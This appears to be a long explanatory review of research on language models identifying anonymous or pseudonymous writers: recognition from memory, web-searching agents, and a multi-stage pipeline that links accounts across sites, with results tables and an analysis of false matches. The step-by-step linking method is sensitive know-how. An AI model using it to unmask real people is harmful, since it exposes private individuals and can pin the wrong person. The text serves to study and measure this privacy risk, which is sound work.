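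These are correlations, so other factors could contribute, such as prominent people writing more distinctively or on narrower subjects. An imitation test gives more direct evidence that the model has learned about particular writers. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, asked for two comments in that user's style, and then asked the same model who had written each one. Opus 5.5 recognized at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments. It recognized none for the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. The model evidently associates some usernames with a style or a set of subjects, although people might not find the imitations convincing.

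More reasoning helped most with writers who were slightly familiar to the model. The researchers ran Fable 5.2 on Reddit comments at its lowest and highest reasoning settings and grouped the accounts by familiarity.

| Familiarity rating | Accuracy at lowest setting | Accuracy at highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 | 0% | 8% |
| 0.75–1.5 | 8% | 38% |
| 1.75–2.5 | 70% | 85% |
| 2.75–3 | 88% | 89% |

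The jump from 8% to 38% comes from only 19 accounts, so its exact size is uncertain. Most of the gain appeared at the highest setting. Similarly, extra reasoning helps models recall obscure facts more than famous ones. People who write online only occasionally could therefore become easier to identify even without a new model, if someone pays for more computation.

Familiarity also affects how consistent the answers are. Fable 5.2 answered the same question five times for each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It was right every time for 25% of comments, wrong every time for 63%, and right only sometimes for 12%. For the most familiar users, it was right all five times on 93% of comments. A model can name a writer who is only somewhat familiar on one attempt and fail on the next, which may be why people who repeated Stevens's test got such different results.

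### Style, subject and other clues

Some researchers cite their own papers in their reviews, which is a strong clue to their identity. In the published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did so, compared with 17% of the others. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, and these produced about a quarter of the model's correct answers, so it must have used other clues for the rest.

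Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, naming the author for 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A longer text contains more of an author's habits but also more facts, so this result doesn't show how much the model relied on style and how much on subject.

To find out how much a model can infer from the subject alone, Desai and colleagues took 34 of the new research papers that Pangram had labeled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 varying amounts of each paper and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher. They counted an answer as correct if either person was one of the paper's authors.

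| What Opus 5.5 received | What it had to answer | Papers with a correct name |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

Keywords identify a field, which usually contains too many researchers for a good guess. A title and abstract describe one particular project, and from these the model named an author for about half the papers. The full text raised the figure to about three quarters, but style alone doesn't account for the increase, because the full text also contains methods, citations and technical detail, and the question changed from who works on the subject to who wrote the paper. There were only 34 papers, so the increase amounts to eight more correct answers.

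The same comparison gives a clearer result on reviews. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer correctly 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when it saw the review itself. The model therefore needed the reviewer's writing, but it could have used either content, such as a favourite objection, or style, such as a punctuation habit. In one signed review for *Nature Sustainability*, Fable 5.2 cited two clues from content (the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher and a specialist view of how income affects happiness) and one from style (British spelling with slightly non-native grammar).

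Stevens's jiu-jitsu paragraphs suggest that style alone can sometimes identify a writer even when the subject is new, but they are one person's test. In the larger study, accuracy fell but did not disappear when another model reworded the texts, which suggests that the models use both style and subject matter.

### Do the explanations show how the model decided?

Piper thought the reasons the models gave were often nonsense. Claude explained its answer on the film review by saying that members of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, famously love the film, which she doubted. ChatGPT attributed her college essay to someone who would clearly grow up to explain complex policy. She concluded that the models were picking up subtle habits in her prose and then inventing detective-style reasoning to explain their answers.

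Desai and colleagues found the explanations more reliable. They extracted checkable factual claims, such as what a researcher works on, from four models' explanations of their answers about ICML reviews. Gemini 4 Argon then checked 5,414 of these claims using web search and found support for 96%. When two models explained their answers about the same text, they largely cited the same evidence.

The explanations also helped somewhat in judging whether an answer was right. Fable 5.2's correct answers more often came with comments on technical reasoning or earlier research. Its answers were more likely to be wrong when the explanation focused on the review's layout, perhaps because the model had found nothing more distinctive.

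None of this settles Piper's question, because a true and consistent explanation can still be a rationalization. Gemini 4 Argon, which checked the claims, was also one of the four models that made them, and most of the models' observations contained no outside fact to check. A better test is to change a clue the model cites and see whether its answer changes.

Desai and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasons decided its answers in a related task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were common. The researchers replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026. At most four of the model's verdicts on either the ideas or the prose changed, no more than when they asked again about the unchanged documents. The original dates may have been real evidence,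 but the verdicts didn't depend on them. Likewise, the reasons a model gives for naming an author could be real clues without having decided the answer.

### Choosing among five authors

Many journals and conferences use double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors don't learn each other's names. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, asked whether a reviewer with a few candidates in mind could use a model to identify a submission's author. For each paper, they gave the models only the title, the abstract and five names. One was the paper's last listed author, and the others were usually researchers on closely related subjects.

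Qwen2.5-72B, a freely available model from 2024, ranked the right person first for 42% of the papers. Twenty graduate researchers in machine learning did the same task on five papers each and were right 11% of the time. Random guessing among five names would be right 20% of the time. That is a better baseline for the model than the human judges' score, which was worse than chance.

The model probably relied mostly on subject matter. Its accuracy rose to 69% when the four other names came from a random mix of fields, because it could rule out people who worked on something else. Gloire and Mitra attribute the remaining success to how researchers frame problems, and say their set-up excluded clues from style. The set-up excluded reference lists and the body of the paper, but an abstract still contains its authors' wording.

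Their safeguard against contamination was also weaker than Desai and colleagues'. They used papers from January 2024 onwards and assumed the models' training data ended in 2023. But Qwen2.5-72B came out in September 2024, so its training data could include some of the papers published before then.

Choosing among five people is much easier than naming someone without a list of candidates. Gloire and Mitra first let their models name authors freely, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. By late 2026, Opus 5.5 could name an author of about half of the 34 papers in the keyword test from the title and abstract alone, although it had two guesses per paper and any of the paper's authors counted.

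Giving the model a list of names may also remove some of the protection that obscurity gives. Gloire and Mitra repeated their test, first with each paper's most published author as the right answer and then with its least published. They took the model's top candidates until their combined confidence reached half of the total, which usually left about two names out of five. The right person was among them 54% of the time for the most published authors and 52% for the least published, compared with about 40% for two names picked at random. The advantage over guessing was modest but nearly the same for both groups.

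## How do models link a pseudonymous account to a person or to another account?

A model can identify a writer it has never come across if it can search the web or compare the writer's posts with other accounts. Lermen and colleagues built and tested both an agent that searches the web for a name, and a method that compares one account with thousands of others.

### An agent that searches the web

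Testing such an agent requires people whose names the researchers already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed details that would directly identify the person, such as web addresses, usernames and code repositories. It replaced the names of projects the user had founded with general descriptions, but kept universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent then read the summary, searched the web, and either named someone or declined.

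It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no name in 86 cases. These users had chosen to reveal who they were, so they were probably easier to identify than people who use a pseudonym for protection.

The agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. Among 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names, it identified 13 correctly and 5 incorrectly after a model removed the names. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their résumés, it got 9 right and 1 wrong. Many in the second group wrote about software engineering in general terms and rarely mentioned an employer or a project, which left the agent little to search for.

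Ko and colleagues tried a similar agent on the AOL search logs from 2006. They chose 40 search histories in which the same places, jobs or unusual interests kept coming up, and excluded people who had searched for their own names. The agent proposed a specific person for ten of them, and the researchers found public evidence to support each match. Because they picked histories rich in clues, the result doesn't show what share of all AOL users an agent could identify.

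### The interviewed scientists

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists among the participants to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result, so a published paper about the same project could reveal who was speaking.

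Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 24 transcripts from scientists that mentioned at least one publication. A web-searching model found what appears to be the right publication for six of them. The model gave its highest confidence rating to seven matches, but Li rejected one because the project still seemed to be under review. For that transcript, the model had still found earlier papers by mostly the same authors. Some of the six publications were theses, which have a single author and so point to one person, while a paper with several authors leaves a small set of candidates.

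Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people and gave no name for the other 22. When the researchers checked those 11 names against the transcripts, they found contradictions in two cases and accepted the other nine.

Those nine matches remain uncertain because the dataset doesn't include the participants' names. The researchers could check only whether a person's public record fitted the transcript, which is how the agent had chosen that person. A colleague from the same laboratory might fit almost as well. Thelma Arnold, by contrast, confirmed that the AOL searches were hers. Ko and colleagues also identified six of the scientists, but couldn't tell whether they were the same six as Li's, because neither team published names.

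Later studies covered all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) found 53 transcripts with checkable evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) counted only transcripts for which the agent named the same person in at least three of four runs, and found 43 (3.4%).

Some participants criticized colleagues or expressed doubts about their own technical skills in the interviews, and they may not want these remarks attached to their names. The interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts published, and that it considered the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

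### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The agent's results don't show how much the model and the search engine each contributed, or how many people the agent would still identify if it had to be more careful. To study these questions, Lermen and colleagues built a method with four separate stages, modelled on the 2008 Netflix attack.

Suppose quietheron, the invented electrician from the cookery forum, also has a page on a site where 50,000 tradespeople advertise under their real names, and someone wants to find it.

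In the first stage, a language model extracts clues from quietheron's posts. It ignores remarks such as "looks delicious" and writes a short list of lasting traits: lives in a particular city, works as an electrician, works on schools, is in their forties, and fishes for pike. It makes a similar list for each of the 50,000 pages. Unlike the Netflix attack, this stage can start from ordinary prose.

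The second stage searches for similar lists using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Electrician who fishes" and "wires buildings, spends weekends with a rod" have almost no words in common, but their embeddings would be close. A standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

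The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by their lengths makes the score depend only on their direction. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. A computer can score 50,000 pages very quickly, and it keeps the highest-scoring ones as a shortlist.

In the third stage, a language model reasons about the shortlist. Suppose it contains these three pages:

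- Page A belongs to an electrician in the right city who works on new houses and coaches football.
- Page B belongs to an electrician in the right city who specializes in schools and mentions a fishing club.
- Page C belongs to an electrician who fishes for pike but has always worked in another city.

The model selects B because A lacks two of the distinctive traits and C's location does not match. A stronger model then compares the fuller text of page B with quietheron's posts and finds that B finished rewiring a school in the same month that quietheron complained about getting home late from a school.

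The fourth stage, calibration, determines whether the match is good enough to report. The stronger model gives the match a confidence score, say 0.94. That score isn't a reliable probability, so the researchers run the method on pairs of accounts whose owners they know and check how often matches with each score are right. If matches scoring above 0.90 are right 99% of the time, someone who wants 99% precision sets the threshold at 0.90, and the method returns page B. With a threshold of 0.97, it would return nothing.

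A stricter threshold lowers recall, so Lermen and colleagues report recall at a fixed precision. Recall at 99% precision, for example, is the share of people the method correctly links when the threshold is strict enough that 99% of its answers are right.

### From LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts

In the first matching experiment, the researchers started with a known person and looked for that person's pseudonymous account, as a stalker or an employer might. They searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. As in the agent test, the owners had publicly linked their two accounts, and a model removed the links and other direct identifiers. Every owner had an account in the pool, which a real searcher couldn't assume.

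For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix attack to this task. They described each user with a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and gave rare attributes more weight. This classical method ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
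| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full method linked about 445 of the 987 people correctly and made four or five mistakes. Letting the stronger model reason for longer made almost no difference at 90% precision but helped considerably at 99%, where success depends on identifying doubtful matches.

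The classical method's score of 0.1% shows how badly a fixed checklist works on conversation. Other older techniques might do better, but the researchers didn't test a stylometric program on these accounts.

### From one film forum to another

The second experiment was closer to the original Netflix attack. Lermen and colleagues collected posts from 9,781 people who in 2024 had posted both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as one for horror films. They treated each person's posts in the main forum as one account and the rest as another, then tried to match the two. A model reduced all the posts to film reviews, each with a title, a date and a rating, so the method couldn't use a person's job or city. Everyone included had mentioned at least one film in both accounts.

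| Films mentioned on both sides | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

People were easier to link the more films they discussed in both places, but at 90% precision the method found only about half of those who discussed ten or more. A 2008 attack singled out 99% of Netflix records using eight ratings with approximate dates, but it compared each record with a slightly distorted copy of part of itself. Reddit users rarely give numerical ratings, so the model had to guess them from the users' tone, and users may discuss the same film over several months.

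Given the same extracted reviews, the classical method linked almost nobody at 99% precision. It is still competitive on tidy data, where only some language models clearly outperform it, and only when there is very little information. Ko and colleagues took 1,000 subscribers from the original Netflix ratings and gave both the classical method and language model agents a few distorted ratings for each subscriber. With eight ratings, the classical method identified 98.3% of subscribers and an agent using GPT-5 identified 99.0%. With two, the classical method identified 56.0%, the GPT-5 agent 79.2%, and an agent using Claude 4.5 53.3%.

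### The same person a year later

The third experiment tested whether the method could link an abandoned Reddit account to a new one. The researchers chose people with at least three years of activity, divided each person's comments into an earlier and a later account, and discarded a year of comments in between. The gap prevented the method from matching two accounts just because they discussed the same news or the same house move. Each account had at least 100 comments. The method tried to match 5,000 earlier accounts to a pool of 10,000 later ones, half of which belonged to other people.

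A model listed each account's lasting traits, and the embedding search produced a shortlist of 15 candidates. The same model then chose the best candidate. To decide which of these matches to trust, Lermen and colleagues ran a tournament among them. In each game, a smaller model compared two matches, such as "earlier account 12 is later account 907" and "earlier account 55 is later account 31", and judged which was more plausible.

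The winner's rating rose and the loser's fell. The ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that match *i* beats match *j* depends on their ratings *r*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

Two matches with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. Each round paired matches with similar ratings, because comparing a very strong match with a very weak one adds little information. Fifteen rounds took about 37,500 comparisons, whereas comparing every match with every other would have taken about 12.5 million. The researchers then accepted matches from the top of the ranking down until precision fell to the level they had chosen.

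| Stages used | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extraction and embedding search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| … and choosing from the shortlist | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| … and the tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Extraction and search did much better than the classical method because they could use everything people said about themselves, whereas the classical method had only a list of the forums where each person had posted. The embedding search put the right account first about 60% of the time, but on its own it reached only 16% recall at 99% precision. Its similarity scores were a poor guide to whether a match was right, because people who had a second account in the pool scored hardly any higher than people who didn't.

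At 99% precision, choosing from the shortlist added only about four percentage points, while the tournament added 18. Much of the method's strength therefore comes from telling good matches from bad ones after finding them. The same ability probably explains part of the increase from 4.4% to 45.1% in the LinkedIn experiment, where the reasoning stage both chose the match and supplied the confidence score.

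The tournament needs a large batch of matches to compare, so it doesn't help someone looking for a single person. When Lermen and colleagues tried it on the film forums, it cut recall at 90% precision by more than half, perhaps because a weaker model was overriding confidence scores from a stronger one.

### Larger pools

As the pool grows, more people resemble the target by chance. If they push the right account off the shortlist, the later stages can't recover it. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the LinkedIn experiment with smaller pools, then extrapolated the trend to pools much larger than any they had tested.

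| Hacker News accounts in the pool | Search and reasoning | Search alone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% | Measured |
| 1 million | 45.1% | 12.1% | Extrapolated |
| 10 million | 36.2% | 0% | Extrapolated |
| 100 million | 27.4% | 0% | Extrapolated |

The figures give recall at 90% precision. For search with reasoning, the extrapolation comes from a straight line fitted to the measured results, where *N* is the number of accounts in the pool:

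$$\text{recall} \approx 98.35 - 8.88\,\log_{10} N$$

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool. This linear trend fits the data well up to 89,000 accounts, but it may not hold over the next thousandfold increase. For the split Reddit histories, a similar line fitted to only three pool sizes gives about 35% recall with a million candidates, and Lermen and colleagues warn that this estimate has large margins of error.

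Recall at 99% precision is less stable. For the full pool of 89,000, it is 33.0% in the pool-size analysis but 45.1% in the main experiment, and the researchers don't explain the difference. With so few errors allowed, two or three confident mistakes can move the threshold a long way.

The pool of candidates can be smaller than the whole platform. Someone looking for quietheron could search only the tradespeople in one city, which might reduce the pool from 50,000 to a few hundred. But if the city is wrong, the pool won't include the right page.

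### Memory and newer models

Hacker News and Reddit posts are probably in the models' training data, so a model might sometimes recognize a person from memory instead of working out who they are. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't fully explain the results, because longer reasoning improved them. But Desai and colleagues later found that longer reasoning also helps a model recognize Reddit users who are only slightly familiar to it, which weakens that argument.

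Recognition mainly exposes people who have published a lot, whereas comparison can expose anyone who has revealed enough in two places.

Wen and Li measured the two effects separately on newer models, using 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with a public presence. The best five of their 15 set-ups each identified about 47–48% of the people, and three of the models could identify 15–28% without web search.

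Most of Lermen and colleagues' experiments used models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody seems to have repeated their matching experiments on models from late 2026, but researchers have used newer models to link anonymous peer reviews, which is a related problem.

### Linking anonymous reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, publishes its reviews without the reviewers' names. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tried to find other reviews by the person who wrote a given review, searching 147,367 reviews from three years. An embedding search narrowed these to 2,000. A language model then compared the reviews in groups of ten, keeping two from each group until no more than 20 remained. The researchers repeated this five times with different groups and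 combined the results.

Nine reviewers supplied 25 of their own reviews as test cases and said which of the results they had written. Another review by the same reviewer appeared in the top five results in 28% of cases and in the top 20 in about 44%. Random guessing would almost never succeed with a pool that large. But 28% is only seven cases, and the study relied on the reviewers' own reports of what they had written.

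*ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) linked anonymous reviews to papers that the reviewers had submitted. This can help identify a reviewer, whereas linking two anonymous reviews doesn't reveal who wrote them. Large conferences often require authors to review other submissions, so the reviewer's own paper may be in the same public collection. Finding it narrows the possible reviewers to that paper's authors, whose names are easy to look up once the conference publishes them.

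Wang and Luo used journals on F1000, a platform where reviewers sign their reviews, so that they could check the method's answers. They removed the names from 298 reviews by 256 people who had also published there. For each review, the method had to find the reviewer's own article among typically about 414 other articles in the same broad research area. It could use each article's title, abstract, and the authors' written response to their own reviewers.

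ECHO first combines 46 measures of similarity in subject, vocabulary and writing style into a single score. A language model then reads and rates each of the top 20 candidates. With GPT-6 Luna, the main model in the study, ECHO ranked the right article first for 34.6% of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4%. Random ranking would do so for 0.5% and 5.3%.

Stronger models did better at the second step. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the right article first for 44.3% of reviews, despite refusing about 9% of the comparisons, and GPT-6 Astra did for 56.4%. No model could exceed 67.4%, because the right article wasn't on the 20-article shortlist for the other reviews. When Wang and Luo had GPT-6 Astra read every candidate for 20 of the reviews, it put the right article in its top ten for 19 of them, compared with 16 when it read only the shortlist. Reading every candidate cost about 24 times as much.

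Both content and style helped ECHO find the right article. It ranked that article first for 28.9% of reviews using content alone and 24.8% using style alone. When another model paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, the information from style fell from 0.43 bits to 0.17, while the information from content hardly changed, from 1.12 bits to 1.09. Paraphrased reviews still reveal which methods a reviewer knows and which objections they tend to raise, and the right article was still in the top ten for 49.7% of them.

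The newer models might have memorized some of the answers, since F1000 publishes its reviews with the reviewers' names and GPT-6 Astra's training data could have included some of them. Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the similarity measures alone ranked the right article first for 26.5% of reviews.

Matching would probably be harder at a real conference, which can have thousands of submissions on closely related subjects. A team of authors also usually writes the response together, which makes any one person's style harder to recognize. In Wang and Luo's test, the reviewer had personally signed the response that the method was meant to find.

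## How often is the wrong person named, and who escapes?

The precision figures for account linking come from searches in which every target had a match. In a real search, the target may not have one. If Quietheron has no page on the tradespeople's site, any name that a linking method returns is wrong. A method that is 99% precise when everyone has a match can return mostly wrong names when few people do.

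### When few targets have a match

Lermen and colleagues calculate precision from four quantities. The share of targets with a match in the pool is π. Among those targets, the method names the right person for a share *T*, names a wrong person for a share *M*, and returns nothing for the rest. Among targets without a match, it names someone for a share *F*, the false-alarm rate.

Out of *N* searches, π*TN* produce the right name. Another π*MN* produce a wrong name although the right person was in the pool, and (1−π)*FN* produce a name although there was nobody to find. Dividing the right names by all the names gives the precision, and *N* cancels:

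$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+\pi M+(1-\pi)F}$$

Take an invented method with *T* = 0.5, *M* = 0.01 and *F* = 0.001. It finds half of the people who can be found and gives a false alarm once in a thousand searches. A million searches would produce these results:

| Targets with a match | Right names | Wrong names, match existed | Wrong names, no match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 250,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 98% |
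| 1 in 10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 100 | 990 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 999 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 5% |

The method compares accounts equally well in every row, but precision falls sharply because the number of false alarms stays near 1,000 while the number of people to find shrinks.

How rare matches are depends on the search. If a company knows that one of its 30 electricians wrote a post, a correct match exists. If someone checks every account on a cookery forum against a register of electricians, most accounts will have no correct match because their owners aren't on the register.

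### One match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 has a match, language models would find at least 9% of the targets that have one, at 90% precision. They added 5,000 accounts with no match in the pool to the 5,000 split Reddit accounts from their matching experiment, and tested the embedding search with and without the choice from the shortlist. They estimated *T*, *M* and *F* from these tests, then put different values of π into the formula.

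With π at one in 10,000 and *T* at 9%, a million searches produce nine right names. A precision of 90% allows one wrong name for every nine right ones, so *F* can be at most about one in a million.

A test with 5,000 unmatched accounts is far too small to measure such a rate. A single false alarm would have put the estimate of *F* at one in 5,000, or 200 wrong names per million searches, and precision at about 4%. Lermen and colleagues don't give the number of false alarms, but the formula can yield 90% precision only if there were none at the threshold they used, making the estimate of *F* zero. In that case π drops out of the formula, which would explain why their recall levels off at about 9% instead of continuing to fall as matches become rarer.

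Even if 5,000 searches produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate *F* could be as high as about 3 in 5,000. This is the 95% upper bound, the rate at which the chance of seeing no false alarms, (1−*F*)<sup>5000</sup>, is 5%. At that rate, a million searches would produce nine right names and about 600 wrong ones, a precision of 1.5%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would require searching about three million unmatched accounts without a false alarm.

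The most likely precision is also well below 90%. To get the highest recall with no false alarms, the threshold must be just above the top score among unmatched accounts in the test. A new unmatched account has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of scoring above that, because each of the 5,001 accounts is equally likely to have the top score. That again gives a precision of about 4%.

The claim is harder to accept because the similarity scores barely separated accounts with a match from accounts without one. Yet a recall of 9% means that about 450 matched accounts passed a threshold that no unmatched account passed. These two results are hard to reconcile if the rare-match test used the same score.

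If *F* could be as high as 3 in 5,000, the experiment supports a claim of 9% recall at 90% precision only when at least one target in about 17 has a match. With a larger pool, a larger share of targets would need to have matches, because each additional stranger might closely resemble a target. The tournament might do better, but Lermen and colleagues didn't test it with rare matches. They also couldn't calculate its precision from the same formula, because it ranks targets against one another.

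### People whose answers are known

Researchers can score a deanonymization method only on people whose identities they can check, and such people are unusual. Lermen and colleagues point out that the Hacker News users, who had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, may not have cared about anonymity. Splitting one Reddit account in two avoids selecting for such users but creates another bias, because both halves were written under a single name. A person with an official account and a secret one may talk about different things on each.

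Lermen and colleagues accept that their method may have lower recall on ordinary pseudonymous users than on the profiles they tested. They argue that the false-alarm rate should still hold, because a well-calibrated method should not make more wrong guesses about an average profile. They conclude that a name the method returns is likely to be right in any setting.

It is plausible that the method should usually return nothing for someone who reveals little, because it has little to match. But the argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because precision depends on how many right names the method returns as well as how many wrong ones. Suppose the invented method keeps the same *M* and *F*, but *T* falls from 0.5 to 0.05 because the targets are careful. Precision drops from 98% to 82% when half of the targets have a match, and from 82% to 31% when one in 100 does.

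The error rates may not carry over either. Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent gave a wrong name for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the Reddit academics and 3% of the Reddit users who had asked for career advice. The two Reddit groups were small and the agent had no adjustable threshold, so some of the variation may be chance. Still, there is reason to expect variation, because members of a small profession or a single laboratory resemble one another more than random users do. A careful writer may also change details, such as the city or the number of children, and the description may then fit a stranger.

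### Can a searcher rely on stated confidence?

Desai and colleagues compared models' stated confidence when naming an author from memory with how often the models were right. The comparison covers the stories, research papers, Reddit comments and published reviews (about 3,100 texts), but not the ICML reviews.

| Model | Correct, all answers | Share of answers with confidence of 25% or more | Correct among those | Wrong with confidence of 80% or more, as a share of all answers |
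|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 25.0% | 86.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 26.7% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 72.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 understates its confidence, so an answer it rates at 25% is much more likely to be correct than that figure suggests. Answers rated 25% or higher include about 80% of all its correct ones. A searcher who kept only those answers would avoid most of the wrong names but still get about 100 of them. Very confident errors were rare, at about nine, or 0.3% of all answers. That percentage is not the error rate among very confident answers. DeepSeek's stated confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether its answers were correct.

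The 87% figure depends on how many of the writers were in the model's training data, just as the precision of a linking method depends on how many targets have a match. Suppose that a model confidently names the right person for 80% of texts by writers in its training data, and a wrong person for 2% of texts by other writers. Its confident names would be right 98% of the time if half of the writers were in its training data, but only 29% of the time if one in 100 were. The 2% is invented but plausible, since Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 25% confidence for about 3% of all the texts. Many of Desai and colleagues' texts were by people with a large public record, so a collection of anonymous posts by ordinary people would probably yield a figure lower than 87%.

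Asking several times helps, because wrong answers tend to change from one attempt to the next, but some stay the same. In the five-run test on 1,240 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same answer every time for 404, and 94 of those answers were wrong.

The wording of the question also matters. Desai and colleagues compared their main prompt, which asked the model for its best answer even if it was unsure, with a plain question about who wrote the text. They tested both on 500 published reviews and 500 Reddit comments that overrepresented writers familiar to Fable 5.2.

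| Texts | Question | Right names | Wrong names | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Best answer, even if unsure | 134 | 308 | 58 |
| Reviews | Plain | 128 | 166 | 206 |
| Reddit comments | Best answer, even if unsure | 181 | 299 | 20 |
| Reddit comments | Plain | 157 | 139 | 204 |

Pressing the model for an answer produced 30 more correct names and 302 more wrong ones. Even without being pressed, it named the wrong person for about three texts in ten.

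### Who escapes, and who is named instead

People who have published little mostly escape recognition. Opus 5.5 didn't name the author of any of the 91 stories by writers completely unfamiliar to it. Fable 5.2 was given 281 comments by Reddit users completely unfamiliar to it, and it gave the right username in all five attempts for only one comment.

Junior researchers were also identified less often than senior ones. Among the six researchers who contributed their own reviews to the study, Opus 5.5 recognized the two most senior in 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four in 23%. Short texts gave their writers some protection too. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter and summarize other people's reviews of a paper.

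None of this protects anyone from a web-searching agent or a linking method.

When a model can't identify a writer but gives a name anyway, it may name someone the writer knows. Kelsey Piper describes an example in The Argument. She gave Claude a friend's messages from a channel on Discord, a chat service, and it named two other friends in that channel, one of them Piper. Given further passages, it named other mutual friends. When Piper tried a different friend's writing, Claude named yet another friend.

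Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from their subculture. A reader suggested that Claude guesses Piper because she is known for playing this guessing game, but that doesn't explain why it also names other friends. Mills's theory, that a model names the best-known writers of a subculture, would also fit if Piper's friends include several of them. Piper doesn't say how many guesses named people outside the circle, so the test can't show how often a wrong guess names a friend.

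If the person wrongly named tends to be someone close to the real author, these errors are worse than random ones. A random name would often be easy to dismiss, but a friend with the same interests and turns of phrase is a believable suspect. The error also exposes the real author, because an investigator who rules out the friend can look next at that person's friends.

Court rulings provide a test with people who are mostly not public figures. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tried to recover the names the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had removed from 7,673 rulings. Only the court knew the answers, so it checked the plausible guesses. Two small models trained on legal text identified a single person, and the other models identified nobody. Most of the answers were words from the ruling or weren't names.

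Nyffenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 50 of the rulings, chosen because other models had made their most reasonable guesses on them. GPT-4 consistently replied that the person wasn't in the text. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy, so the result doesn't show that it was unable to identify people.

The researchers then looked for rulings that people could identify, and matched seven by hand to newspaper coverage, using clues such as the file number or the length of the sentence. No single article was enough, because each mentioned different facts about the person. The models identified none of the seven from the ruling alone. With a search of about 1,700 articles, about 1,000 of them unrelated to the cases, GPT-4 identified five but missed the two that the researchers had found easiest.

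All seven of those people had press coverage, so the test doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would have taken a name from coverage of another case if the right articles had been missing. An agent can now search for articles itself, so people whose cases were in the newspapers are probably easier to identify than they were in 2023. People whose cases were never reported remain hard to identify, and a search for them is more likely to produce the wrong name.

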